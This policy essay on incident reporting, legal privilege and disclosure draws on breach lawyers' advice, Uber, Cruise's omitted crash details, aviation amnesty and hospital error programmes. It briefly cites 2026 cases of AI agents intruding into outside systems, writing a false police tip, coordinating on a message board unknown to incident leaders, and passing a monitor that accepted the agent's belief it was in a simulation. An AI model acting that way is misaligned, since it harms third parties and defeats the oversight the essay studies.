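Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They relied on notes because early participants were uncomfortable with recording, and they did not interview companies' in-house general counsel. Woods and colleagues did not track how many people declined to take part, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Their paper uses the same 69 interviews as Schwarcz and colleagues' paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

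The participants also had their own interests. Investigators resent losing control of their work to lawyers, and lawyers gain business from the belief that privilege is essential. Other changes may explain part of the decline in reports. Woods and colleagues found that investigators typically gave insurers a discount of about 30%, and a firm working for less may prefer not to write a long report. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, also became more common, and it leads to fewer lawsuits than the theft of customer data.

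Even so, the main finding is credible. Lawyers described the practice themselves and named the ruling that had changed their advice. Later guidance from outside the study also supports it. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by Debevoise, the firm that advised Capital One, tells companies to give investigators a scope of work that excludes remediation, pay them from the legal budget and limit who reads the report. The harm to security is less certain, because nobody in the interviews measured whether companies without reports suffered more breaches.

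A rough calculation suggests that the lawyers may be overcautious. If a written report would add $2 million to the cost of a lawsuit, and a breach has a 4% chance of leading to one, the report adds $80,000 to the expected legal cost. A large company could easily save more than that by preventing a second breach. But the lawyer would have to explain a lawsuit, while the technical staff, the insurer and perhaps other companies benefit from better security.

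Companies will keep records without legal protection if they need them enough. They commission audits and security tests before a breach, for example, even though courts rarely treat these documents as privileged, and most people interviewed thought they had good reason to do so. Lawyers sometimes softened the language, and one told testers to leave a terrible result as a draft. These documents lost some candour, but much less than those written after a breach.

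### Uber and the crime of concealment

Missing reports are hard to punish, but the conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer from 2015 to 2017, shows that American criminal law does punish covering up a breach. In 2016, while the FTC was already investigating Uber's data security, two hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers from storage that the company rented from Amazon. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, arranged to treat the hack as a "bug bounty", the kind of payment companies make to researchers who report flaws, and had the hackers sign nondisclosure agreements (Courthouse News, *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up*, 2025). Uber paid them $100,000 and disclosed the breach a year later under a new chief executive.

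A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision, which means knowing of a felony and actively hiding it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today (2025). Sullivan appealed, arguing that the jury should have had to find a link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. He also argued that if the obstruction consisted of withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025). The appeals court rejected both arguments in March 2025. It upheld the convictions again in November in an amended opinion, *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), and refused a rehearing by the full court.

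These crimes require more than a failure to tell the public. Sullivan took steps to disguise what had happened while a federal agency was asking about the same subject. A lawyer who tells an investigator not to write a report has probably not done this, provided the company answers official questions truthfully. Companies therefore risk prosecution if they falsify the record of an incident, but criminal law leaves them largely free to write little down.

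Misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony, may fit agent incidents poorly because it requires an underlying felony. Uber's hackers had committed one. An AI agent, however, cannot be convicted of a crime, and its developer may have lacked the intent that hacking law requires. Obstruction charges are a more realistic risk for a developer that misleads a federal agency already examining its safety practices.

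Since the verdict, security officers have said they want personal insurance and a lawyer's approval for decisions about disclosure. These measures would protect the officers, but they don't show that companies now disclose more. An officer who fears prosecution wants a written record that they told their superiors, while a company that fears discovery in a lawsuit would rather not have one. Handing disclosure decisions to lawyers reassures the officer and may leave even less in writing.

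### The European rule on withheld evidence

European law is about to make withholding records more expensive. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes liability for defects regardless of fault.

Under Article 9, once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so a developer might have to explain a transcript as well as hand it over.

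Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The claimant must still prove the damage and, normally, that the defect caused it.

The presumption discourages companies from hiding a bad record, but it has less effect on a company that never made one, because evidence that does not exist is not at the defendant's disposal. A second presumption partly fills this gap. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect. It can presume causation in the same way.

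Suppose a developer faces a €10 million claim, and its records would have a 30% chance of proving a defect. If it keeps the records and has to disclose them, it expects to pay €3 million. If it keeps none, and claimants have only a 10% chance of proving a defect without them, it expects to pay €1 million. The presumption for refusing disclosure doesn't change that comparison. But if the complexity presumption raises the claimant's chance of winning without records to 40%, the developer expects to pay €4 million and is better off keeping them. A developer whose product was not at fault may also need records to rebut either presumption.

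American courts can punish a company that destroys electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can presume they were unfavourable to the company. These sanctions concern records that once existed, and no general rule of discovery requires a company to investigate its own failures and write down the results.

The directive will cover few incidents like those of 2026. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used professionally. Someone could claim if a faulty agent deleted their family photographs. A model that misbehaves in a developer's own tests may not yet be on the market. The disclosure rules do not help victims who have not noticed the harm.

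### Which records of an agent incident would exist

An AI developer usually starts with a much fuller record, in the agent's logs, than breach investigators, who often have to reconstruct what an intruder did from scattered traces. The table separates the records that routine work produces from those that someone has to decide to create.

| Record | Does it exist without an investigation? | How it can be missing or misleading |
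|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agent's actions | Usually | The developer deletes them on a schedule, or never reads them |
| The model's written reasoning | The model produces it, but the developer must save it | It may be wrong about what the agent is doing |
| Monitor alerts | Only if a monitor was running and noticed something | The developer did not use a monitor on that test |
| Internal messages | Yes, if staff discuss the event in writing | Staff move the discussion to calls |
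| Timeline, cause and list of affected systems | No | Nobody writes them down |
| Searches for similar cases and repeat experiments | No | Nobody runs them |
| Recommendations | No | Staff give them orally |

The first four kinds of record would be hard to protect from discovery, because developers create them for ordinary work. The last three correspond to the report that breach lawyers try to avoid. In the OpenAI case, the 27 June alert existed before anyone expected a lawsuit, but someone had to investigate to connect it with the July intrusion. Similarly, Anthropic had the transcript of its January intrusion for months before it had any written account of an intrusion.

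Lawyers may find even the last three difficult to protect. A breached company can hire outsiders through its lawyers, but an AI developer's own engineers usually understand its models best, and they investigate misbehaviour partly to improve the next model. Under the test in the Capital One case, a court would probably find that the engineers would have produced much the same analysis without any threat of a lawsuit. To get protection, a developer could run a second investigation through its lawyers, but few outside experts know its systems well enough to do this quickly.

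Lawyers also find it harder to stop inquiries into agent misbehaviour altogether, because companies need them to improve their models. In this respect, the inquiries resemble the audits that companies continued to commission without privilege. The disclosures of 2026 support the comparison. Anthropic published a list of measures that could have prevented its intrusions, the kind of passage breach lawyers remove, and OpenAI published its earlier warning signs. However, both companies were under unusual public scrutiny, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted a close investigation of the German wiki incident. OpenAI denied this.

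Leaving out the analysis may also protect an AI developer less than it protected Capital One's peers. A plaintiff who obtains the transcripts can have an AI model review them, as Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million of its own. Regulators without a subpoena, insurers and other developers would not have the transcripts. They depend on what the company chooses to write and share, so they would lose the most if it wrote nothing.

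Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege that would protect a company's analysis, even if the company shared it with insurers or regulators, and a new duty to preserve and disclose the raw evidence. The proposal would suit agent incidents quite well, since software already collects most of the evidence. But transcripts can contain customers' private data and details of security flaws, so a court would have to restrict who could read them. A developer could also satisfy the duty by handing over millions of pages that a small claimant could not afford to search, even with AI.

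The payment card industry uses a simpler method, with rules that require a certified investigator to examine a breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards body. Target accepted that plaintiffs could obtain the report from this investigation, and claimed protection from disclosure only for a separate investigation that its lawyers ran. An AI reporting law could likewise require a written account of what the agent did, when staff first noticed and which safeguard failed. The developer's lawyers could still argue over the wording of the account, but could no longer tell engineers not to write one.

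## Cruise and the incomplete crash report of 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), already had the kind of reporting duty that legislators might impose on developers of AI agents. A federal order required it to report serious crashes within a day and to describe what happened before, during and after each one. In October 2023, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the street. Cruise filed its first report about 17 hours later but left out the dragging.

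### What Cruise knew and whom it told

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

Most of what is known about events inside the company comes from a report that Cruise (2024) published in January. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it after reviewing 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 people. At 3:45 am an engineer told colleagues in a company chat channel that the car had apparently moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials that morning, although some of those who gave the briefings said they had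 not.

| Audience | What Cruise first told them on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Press | The car stopped immediately, with a clip that ended around the moment of impact | Cruise never showed it to them; it acknowledged the dragging on 24 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | A summary without the dragging, and a video that cut out | That afternoon |
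| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A summary without the dragging, and a video whose content is disputed | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | By the commission's account, that the car stopped on impact | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | A full video, with no mention of the dragging until they asked | At the meeting |

The first press statement was an honest mistake, because the people who wrote it did not yet know about the dragging. But senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 am and decided not to correct the statement. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped at once. On 5 October a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to reply.

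Cruise assigned the NHTSA reports to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first one. Before the second, he asked colleagues for any updates on the incident or the pedestrian. One answered that there were none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that nothing had changed. No lawyer appears to have checked the second report. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 2 November, in a notice recalling its cars. It corrected its crash report the next day, after GM pressed it to.

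### Carelessness or concealment

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise had planned to play the video and let officials ask questions, but the presenter's internet connection kept failing. The best evidence for this explanation is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video before filing the written report, and played it several times for city officials. Hiding the dragging from one agency while showing it to others would have made little sense.

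Other evidence is less favourable to Cruise. In notes from preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer calls the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly". Staff knew after the meeting that the video had cut out before that movement, but they did not call NHTSA to explain what was missing. According to second-hand accounts, an employee who attended the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging.

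In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California credited the company with sharing some privileged documents and information that prosecutors could not otherwise have obtained. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, had not interviewed any regulators and was still reviewing documents when it reported, so the prosecutors may have had better evidence. But a company's negotiated admission does not show which employee had that intent. Cruise clearly misled the press on purpose. Its incomplete account to regulators probably began as carelessness and became harder to excuse the longer staff left it uncorrected.

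Little evidence suggests that fear of lawsuits caused the omission. Executives spent the first night worrying about headlines that blamed the robotaxi for a collision the Nissan had caused. Lawyers and other staff raised legal concerns a week later, when the DMV asked for a longer video. But the main pressure was reputational, and protecting Cruise from lawsuits over what it reported would not have removed it.

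### What the omission cost

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in penalties. NHTSA collected $1.5 million for the incomplete reports, and the criminal fine was $500,000. The Public Utilities Commission collected $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days that Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000. Separately, Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million to settle her claim over the crash itself (SFist, 2024).

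The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) explains that a company breaks the commission's honesty rule if it misleads the commission by omitting essential facts, whatever its motive. The officials in charge of the case also objected to a Cruise blog post that claimed the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission did not need to prove intent, so this kind of rule would avoid the long argument over what Cruise's staff were thinking.

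The business losses were much more serious. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles to change their software and cut its workforce by 24%. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left. Fortune (2024) reported that the Justice Department and the SEC had opened investigations. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

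The omission caused only part of this. One of the DMV's two reasons for the suspension was that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian. A complete report on the first day would have revealed the same fault, so Cruise might have lost its permits anyway. Quinn Emanuel nevertheless called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

The fines alone would have been a weak incentive to disclose. If disclosure costs $20 million, as in the earlier examples, a $2.1 million penalty for concealment makes disclosure cheaper only when the chance of exposure is above about 90%. Exposure was close to certain at Cruise, because NHTSA and the city had seen the video within a day.

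### NHTSA's Standing General Order

NHTSA issued the reporting order in 2021. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

At the time of Cruise's crash, a company had to report certain kinds of crash within one day and update the report on the tenth day. If it learned anything materially new, it also had to file an update by the middle of the following month. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement with Cruise, quotes the instruction to provide "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some Cruise staff had thought they needed to describe only the collision itself. Cruise's first report might have satisfied California's AI law, which requires only a short,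 plain statement of the incident.

The current version dates from June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as keeping the basic structure while significantly easing some of the duties. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | 5 days | 5 days |
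| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Middle of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Middle of the next month | No report |

The five days run from "notice", which NHTSA defines broadly. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit is enough, even if the company has not verified it. A company therefore cannot delay a report by taking a long time to decide what happened. It has to report the information it has and update the report later.

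Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA intends to publish the rest. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Cruise's first report was incomplete for 31 days and its second for 23. At the maximum daily rate, the penalty for those days would be almost exactly the $1.5 million Cruise paid. This may be a coincidence, because the rate was slightly lower then and the settlement does not show how NHTSA calculated the sum.

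The longer deadline would not have helped Cruise write a complete report. Nearly 11 hours before the first filing, its engineer had worked out what happened, and the company repeated the omission a week later.

### What the crash reports can and cannot show

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to find possible defects, and in a 2026 notice it called the reported crashes "a primary source of information" about such defects. On 16 October 2023, it opened an investigation into Cruise over four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and NHTSA knew about the other two only from social media. The order does not require a report if a car comes dangerously close to someone but hits nothing.

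The reports are much less useful for comparing safety. A robotaxi crash must be included even if the car only scrapes a post and causes $200 of damage, while a crash involving Level 2 assistance can be left out even if the car has to be towed. Companies have also put systems in the wrong category, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the errors. A single crash can have several versions of its report, so anyone counting crashes has to remove the duplicates first.

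The order collects crash reports but not the distance each fleet drives, so its data cannot give a crash rate. In the 2024 settlement, NHTSA filled this gap for Cruise by requiring it to report its mileage for each postal district. Even with mileage, serious events are too rare to give a precise rate. Cruise counted the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in five million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one injury per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

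Companies also differ in how much they can detect. Within seconds of a collision, a Cruise car sent a recording to a remote support centre. A manufacturer whose cars send back little data may hear of a minor crash only if the driver complains. Companies with better monitoring will therefore tend to report more incidents, as will AI developers that search their transcripts.

The narrative field could explain some of these differences, but a company can ask to keep it confidential. Outsiders may therefore learn that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian but not what the car did next.

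### What exposed the omission

NHTSA learned of the dragging from the video that Cruise sent it. The DMV heard about it from another government agency and then demanded the footage. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a different video, without the camera angles that showed the movement best. Officials insisted on the original, which Cruise uploaded that day. The Public Utilities Commission had also demanded video, on 5 October.

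| What exposed the omission | At Cruise | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A recording | 45 seconds of video from nine cameras | The developer usually has a transcript, which may be very long |
| A second source | Emergency crews, bystanders and the victim | The affected system's logs, if somebody checks them |
| Several agencies | Officials compared what Cruise had told them | Few agencies receive reports, and they may all receive the same short one |
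| Power to demand evidence | The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits | A state can subpoena records, but California's AI law gives it no permit to suspend |

The recording is the part of the Cruise case that best applies to AI agents, but an agent's transcript is harder to interpret than a video of a car moving with a person underneath. One Cruise employee who first saw the full video at the city meeting described noticing the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". By contrast, the monitor that Anthropic tested on the PyPI attack accepted Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

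A second source, evidence from outside the developer, is less dependable. Hugging Face had its own evidence of OpenAI's intrusion, but two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, and the Philadelphia police could not tell that an AI agent had written their false tip. A near miss inside a developer's own network may leave no outside evidence.

Regulators would also have less leverage over an AI company than they had over Cruise. Cruise needed permits to carry passengers in driverless cars, so it had a strong reason to cooperate once the DMV suspended them. It published a report marked as privileged, and a judge at the Public Utilities Commission had ordered it to attach the findings to its settlement proposal. OpenAI had less to lose when California subpoenaed it in 2026, and according to the state, it handed over little that was new.

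A reporting law for agents could make up for some of this by requiring developers to attach the raw record. NHTSA already had the video of the crash, so it could open its investigation more than two weeks before Cruise's written reports mentioned the dragging. For an agent, the equivalent would be the transcript from the first unauthorised action until somebody stopped the run. Only the regulator would see customers' data and any unrepaired security flaws.

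The law could also require a signature from somebody who has read that record. At Cruise, the person who filed the report did not know what the engineers knew. OpenAI had a similar problem in July 2026, when its incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board.

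## Reporting under legal protection in aviation and hospitals

Cruise reported its crash under threat of penalties. Regulators have also tried protecting people who report, as in aviation, where they promise pilots and air traffic controllers not to punish an honest mistake if somebody reports it. Some American hospitals tell patients about medical errors and offer compensation before anyone sues. Legal protection seems to bring in more reports, though the evidence is weaker than its supporters suggest, and it matters a great deal who receives the reports. Telling patients about errors has not caused the surge in lawsuits that hospitals feared, at least where the hospitals also offered compensation.

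### The amnesty for near collisions

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for American pilots and punishes those who break them. By the late 1960s it suspected that fear of punishment was keeping pilots from reporting near mid-air collisions. For its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report revealed a violation.

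The FAA had planned to offer the amnesty for one year. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), it extended the amnesty to the end of 1971 so that it could measure the effect of any changes it made after the first year's study. The amnesty then lapsed, but in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) the FAA still promised to answer reports with corrective steps rather than discipline.

Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports fell dramatically after the immunity ended, until there were too few to be useful. This is the closest thing to an American before-and-after test, but it is weak evidence. Eisenbraun took the claim from testimony to Congress by people defending a later immunity, and he gives no counts. He also says the earlier immunity lasted about a year, while the FAA's own circulars show that it lasted four. The FAA cancelled its postage-free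 reporting form on the day the immunity ended, so some pilots may have stopped reporting because it had become more trouble.

Later counts show that such figures are unreliable. After a controllers' strike in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the national database. The FAA then raised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589 (Moore 1987, *Aviation Safety*). The 1984 count almost doubled although pilots had done nothing differently. An authority can therefore cause underreporting, and it has some reason to tolerate it when low numbers make the authority look good.

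### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. According to General Aviation News (2012), a United Airlines crew had earlier told their company about a similar close call. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975. The programme offered immunity, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008), a blog post quoting the agency's chronology. After six months it had received no reports, writes AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the system would work only if someone else received the reports. NASA, which also does aviation research, took on that role in April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting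 system*.

The present rules of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event or a hazard on a form and sends it to NASA.
2. NASA checks for crimes and accidents. It passes those reports on with the names attached, crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), with the FAA informed in both cases.
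3. For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip bearing the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
4. NASA alerts the FAA to urgent hazards and publishes its findings.

The FAA may not use these reports in enforcement. If it hears of the same event from another source, it can still investigate and make a finding, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence as long as:

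- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The ten days run from the violation, or from the date when the person became aware of it or should have, so a pilot who avoids finding out gains no extra time.

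The system can lead to quick fixes. Two pilots each reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to 3,500 feet, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. Neither pilot alone could have known that this was a pattern, but NASA had both reports and told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

### Did the immunity bring in the reports?

The failure of 1975 suggests that immunity is not enough if the agency that enforces the rules also receives the reports. But the second programme differed from the first in more than NASA's involvement. Its designers removed the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft from the database, after which the pilots' organisations, which had opposed the first programme, agreed to recommend the second to their members. Eisenbraun also cites a witness who said that reports rose tenfold under NASA, which cannot be right if there had been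 none before.

In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity. He complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in two years, while the FAA completed 324. On those figures, the immunity blocked about a quarter of the cases. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures, which leaves about 37 cases.

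Kaplow and Shavell's model supports Bond's point in principle. In the model, people who confess should pay as much as they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. Under ASRS they pay nothing, so the program gives up some deterrence in exchange for information.

Under a compromise between the two sides, from 1979 a report protected only the person who sent it, and only if that person had no earlier violation since the programme began. Before then, one report had protected everybody involved in an event. After the change, the number of reports grew from just over 5,000 a year to about 32,000, a figure given in *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and to about 61,000 by 2012, according to General Aviation News. This growth suggests that immunity was not the main reason for reporting, but air traffic also grew and filing became easier. The compromise may also have raised the count, because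 two pilots and a controller who once needed one report between them now needed three.

People plainly report for other reasons too. AOPA says that about 42% of reports have nothing to do with a violation.

Figures from the 1979 dispute suggest that immunity has limits. ASRS managers examined about 3,300 queries in which the FAA had asked whether anybody had reported a particular incident. NASA had a report on file for only 175 of them, or 5%, although filing was free and might have spared those involved a penalty. Some of the incidents may have fallen outside the immunity, and an evaluation that year found that few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew much about the system. An offer of protection cannot encourage people to report if they have never heard of it or do not realise they have done anything wrong.

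### Denmark and the European Union

Denmark made a sharper change in 2001. Its air traffic controllers had risked punishment if they reported that two aircraft had come too close. A new law made such reports compulsory and confidential, and protected those who sent them from prosecution and discipline. The protection applied only to reports made within 72 hours and did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. The law also made it an offence to fail to report or to break the confidentiality.

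*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group, gives the result. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. Extra traffic could not explain so large a rise. But Denmark introduced a duty to report and legal protection for those who did at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects using these figures. Some of the additional reports were probably about minor events that controllers would not previously have thought worth reporting.

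| Change | Reports before | Reports after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US amnesty ends, 1971 | No figures | "Fell dramatically" | The FAA withdrew the form |
| NASA replaces the FAA as recipient, 1976 | None in six months | 1,464 in a quarter | Pilots' organisations gave their support |
| US immunity narrows, 1979 | Over 5,000 a year | About 61,000 a year by 2012 | More flights, easier filing, several reports per event |
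| Danish law, 2001 | About 15 a year | About 980 in the first year | Reporting became compulsory |

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a similar combination across the Union. Pilots, controllers, engineers and certain other staff must report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their organisation then has 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

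In return, an employer may not penalise staff because of what they reported, and a state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from the report. National criminal law still applies. The protection also does not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard for an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Regulators call this a "just culture". It shows that one law can both require reports and protect the people who make them, provided that the duty also falls on the organisation and the protection goes mainly to its staff.

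### More reports and safer flying

A rise in reports does not prove that safety has improved or worsened. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, more than in any of the three previous years, but the number of mid-air collisions was the second lowest in twenty years. Moore adds that the FAA accepted a report of a near collision whenever the pilot believed there had been one, whatever the distance between the aircraft.

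Reports also don't prevent accidents unless someone acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington in January 2025, Fortune (2025) described earlier near misses there. The FAA had counted 1,760 near collisions nationwide in fiscal year 2023 and 1,757 in fiscal year 2024, so continued reporting had not brought the number down.

Someone also has to read the reports. The director of ASRS told InvestigateWest that its funding had stayed flat since 1997, and that about ten part-time experts reviewed the reports while the number of reports kept breaking records. Bond had claimed in 1979 that the FAA already knew most of what ASRS told it. His critics could cite examples like Las Vegas, but nobody seems to have measured how many accidents the system prevented.

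### Telling patients about errors

Hospitals are a better test than aviation of whether disclosing errors leads to lawsuits, because hospitals have to face patients who were harmed, whereas a pilot who reports a near miss has usually harmed no one.

In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began a policy, fully in place by 2003, of investigating when something went wrong and telling the patient what staff had found. If the care had been at fault, the hospital apologised and offered compensation. If it judged the care reasonable, it explained why and defended any claim. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compares the periods before and after the policy, using data from 1995 to 2007.

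| Measure | Before | After | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | 0.64 (0.44–0.95) |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | 0.35 (0.22–0.58) |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | |
| Total liability costs | | | 0.41 (0.26–0.66) |

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later part of the period. If claims would have dropped by 20% anyway, the programme itself would have reduced them by about a further 20%, and the upper end of the interval would allow for a 19% rise. The fall in lawsuits is much harder to attribute to the wider trend. If lawsuits would also have dropped by 20% anyway, even the least favourable figure in their interval would leave a fall of more than a quarter.

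Michigan's hospitals were well placed to admit errors and compensate patients. They employed their doctors and insured them through their own company, so one organisation could do both. State law also required patients to give about six months' notice before suing, which gave the hospitals time to investigate and make an offer.

Studies of several hospitals found smaller effects. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and other outcomes did not change significantly. Liability did not worsen at any of them. In an earlier study of the same programme, Mello and colleagues (2017) found that 91% of the events it handled did not qualify for compensation. The median payment for those that did was $75,000, and only 5% of all events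 led to a claim or lawsuit.

The Massachusetts results are probably the better guide, since that study had a comparison group. Based on them, disclosure is unlikely to save a hospital much money, but the hospital also has little reason to stay silent.

### Why apology laws did not have the same effect

Most American states have passed laws that stop a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence in a malpractice suit. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019) tested this in *“Sorry” Is Never Enough*, using eight years of claims from a large insurer that covered 90% of the doctors in one specialty. The laws did not reduce malpractice risk. They increased the chance of a lawsuit for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, and made no significant difference to the chance of a claim for those who did.

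A likely reason for the difference is that a patient who wakes from an operation with a new injury suspects a mistake even without an apology, whereas a patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis may have no idea until the doctor apologises. The law keeps that apology out of court, but the patient now knows to look for other evidence.

Michigan's patients also got that information, along with an explanation and, where it was due, money. An apology law provides neither the explanation nor the money. Many such laws protect only expressions of sympathy, so if a doctor says "I gave you the wrong drug", the statement may still be used as evidence. Doctors who learn that an apology is now safe may also apologise without training or without a hospital that is ready to pay.

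Disclosing errors can bring more claims and still save money. Suppose a hospital injures 100 patients through errors. If it says nothing, 10 find out and sue, at an average cost of $400,000 including lawyers, or $4 million in all. If it tells everyone and 30 claim, settling each for $100,000 costs $3 million. At $150,000 each, the total would be $4.5 million, more than the cost of silence. The outcome depends on how many victims would have found out anyway and on how much a quick settlement saves. The studies of disclosure programmes and of apology laws therefore do not really conflict.

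### A privilege for safety records

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is closer to what a developer's lawyers might want. If a hospital collects error reports and sends them, with its analysis, to a "patient safety organisation" that the federal health department has listed, that material becomes privileged, with narrow exceptions such as evidence of a crime. The Act also forbids hospitals from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

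The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or anything the hospital collects separately from its safety reporting system. An injured patient can still get the record and hire an expert to interpret it.

Most of the litigation has been about records with two purposes. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's highest court held that a hospital could not use the Act to protect an incident report that state rules required it to make. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court softened this position by allowing a hospital that meets its state duties in some other way to keep its safety material privileged. The federal health department took a similar position in its 2016 guidance. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to records of "adverse medical incidents", and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017) the state's Supreme Court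 held that the Act did not override that right.

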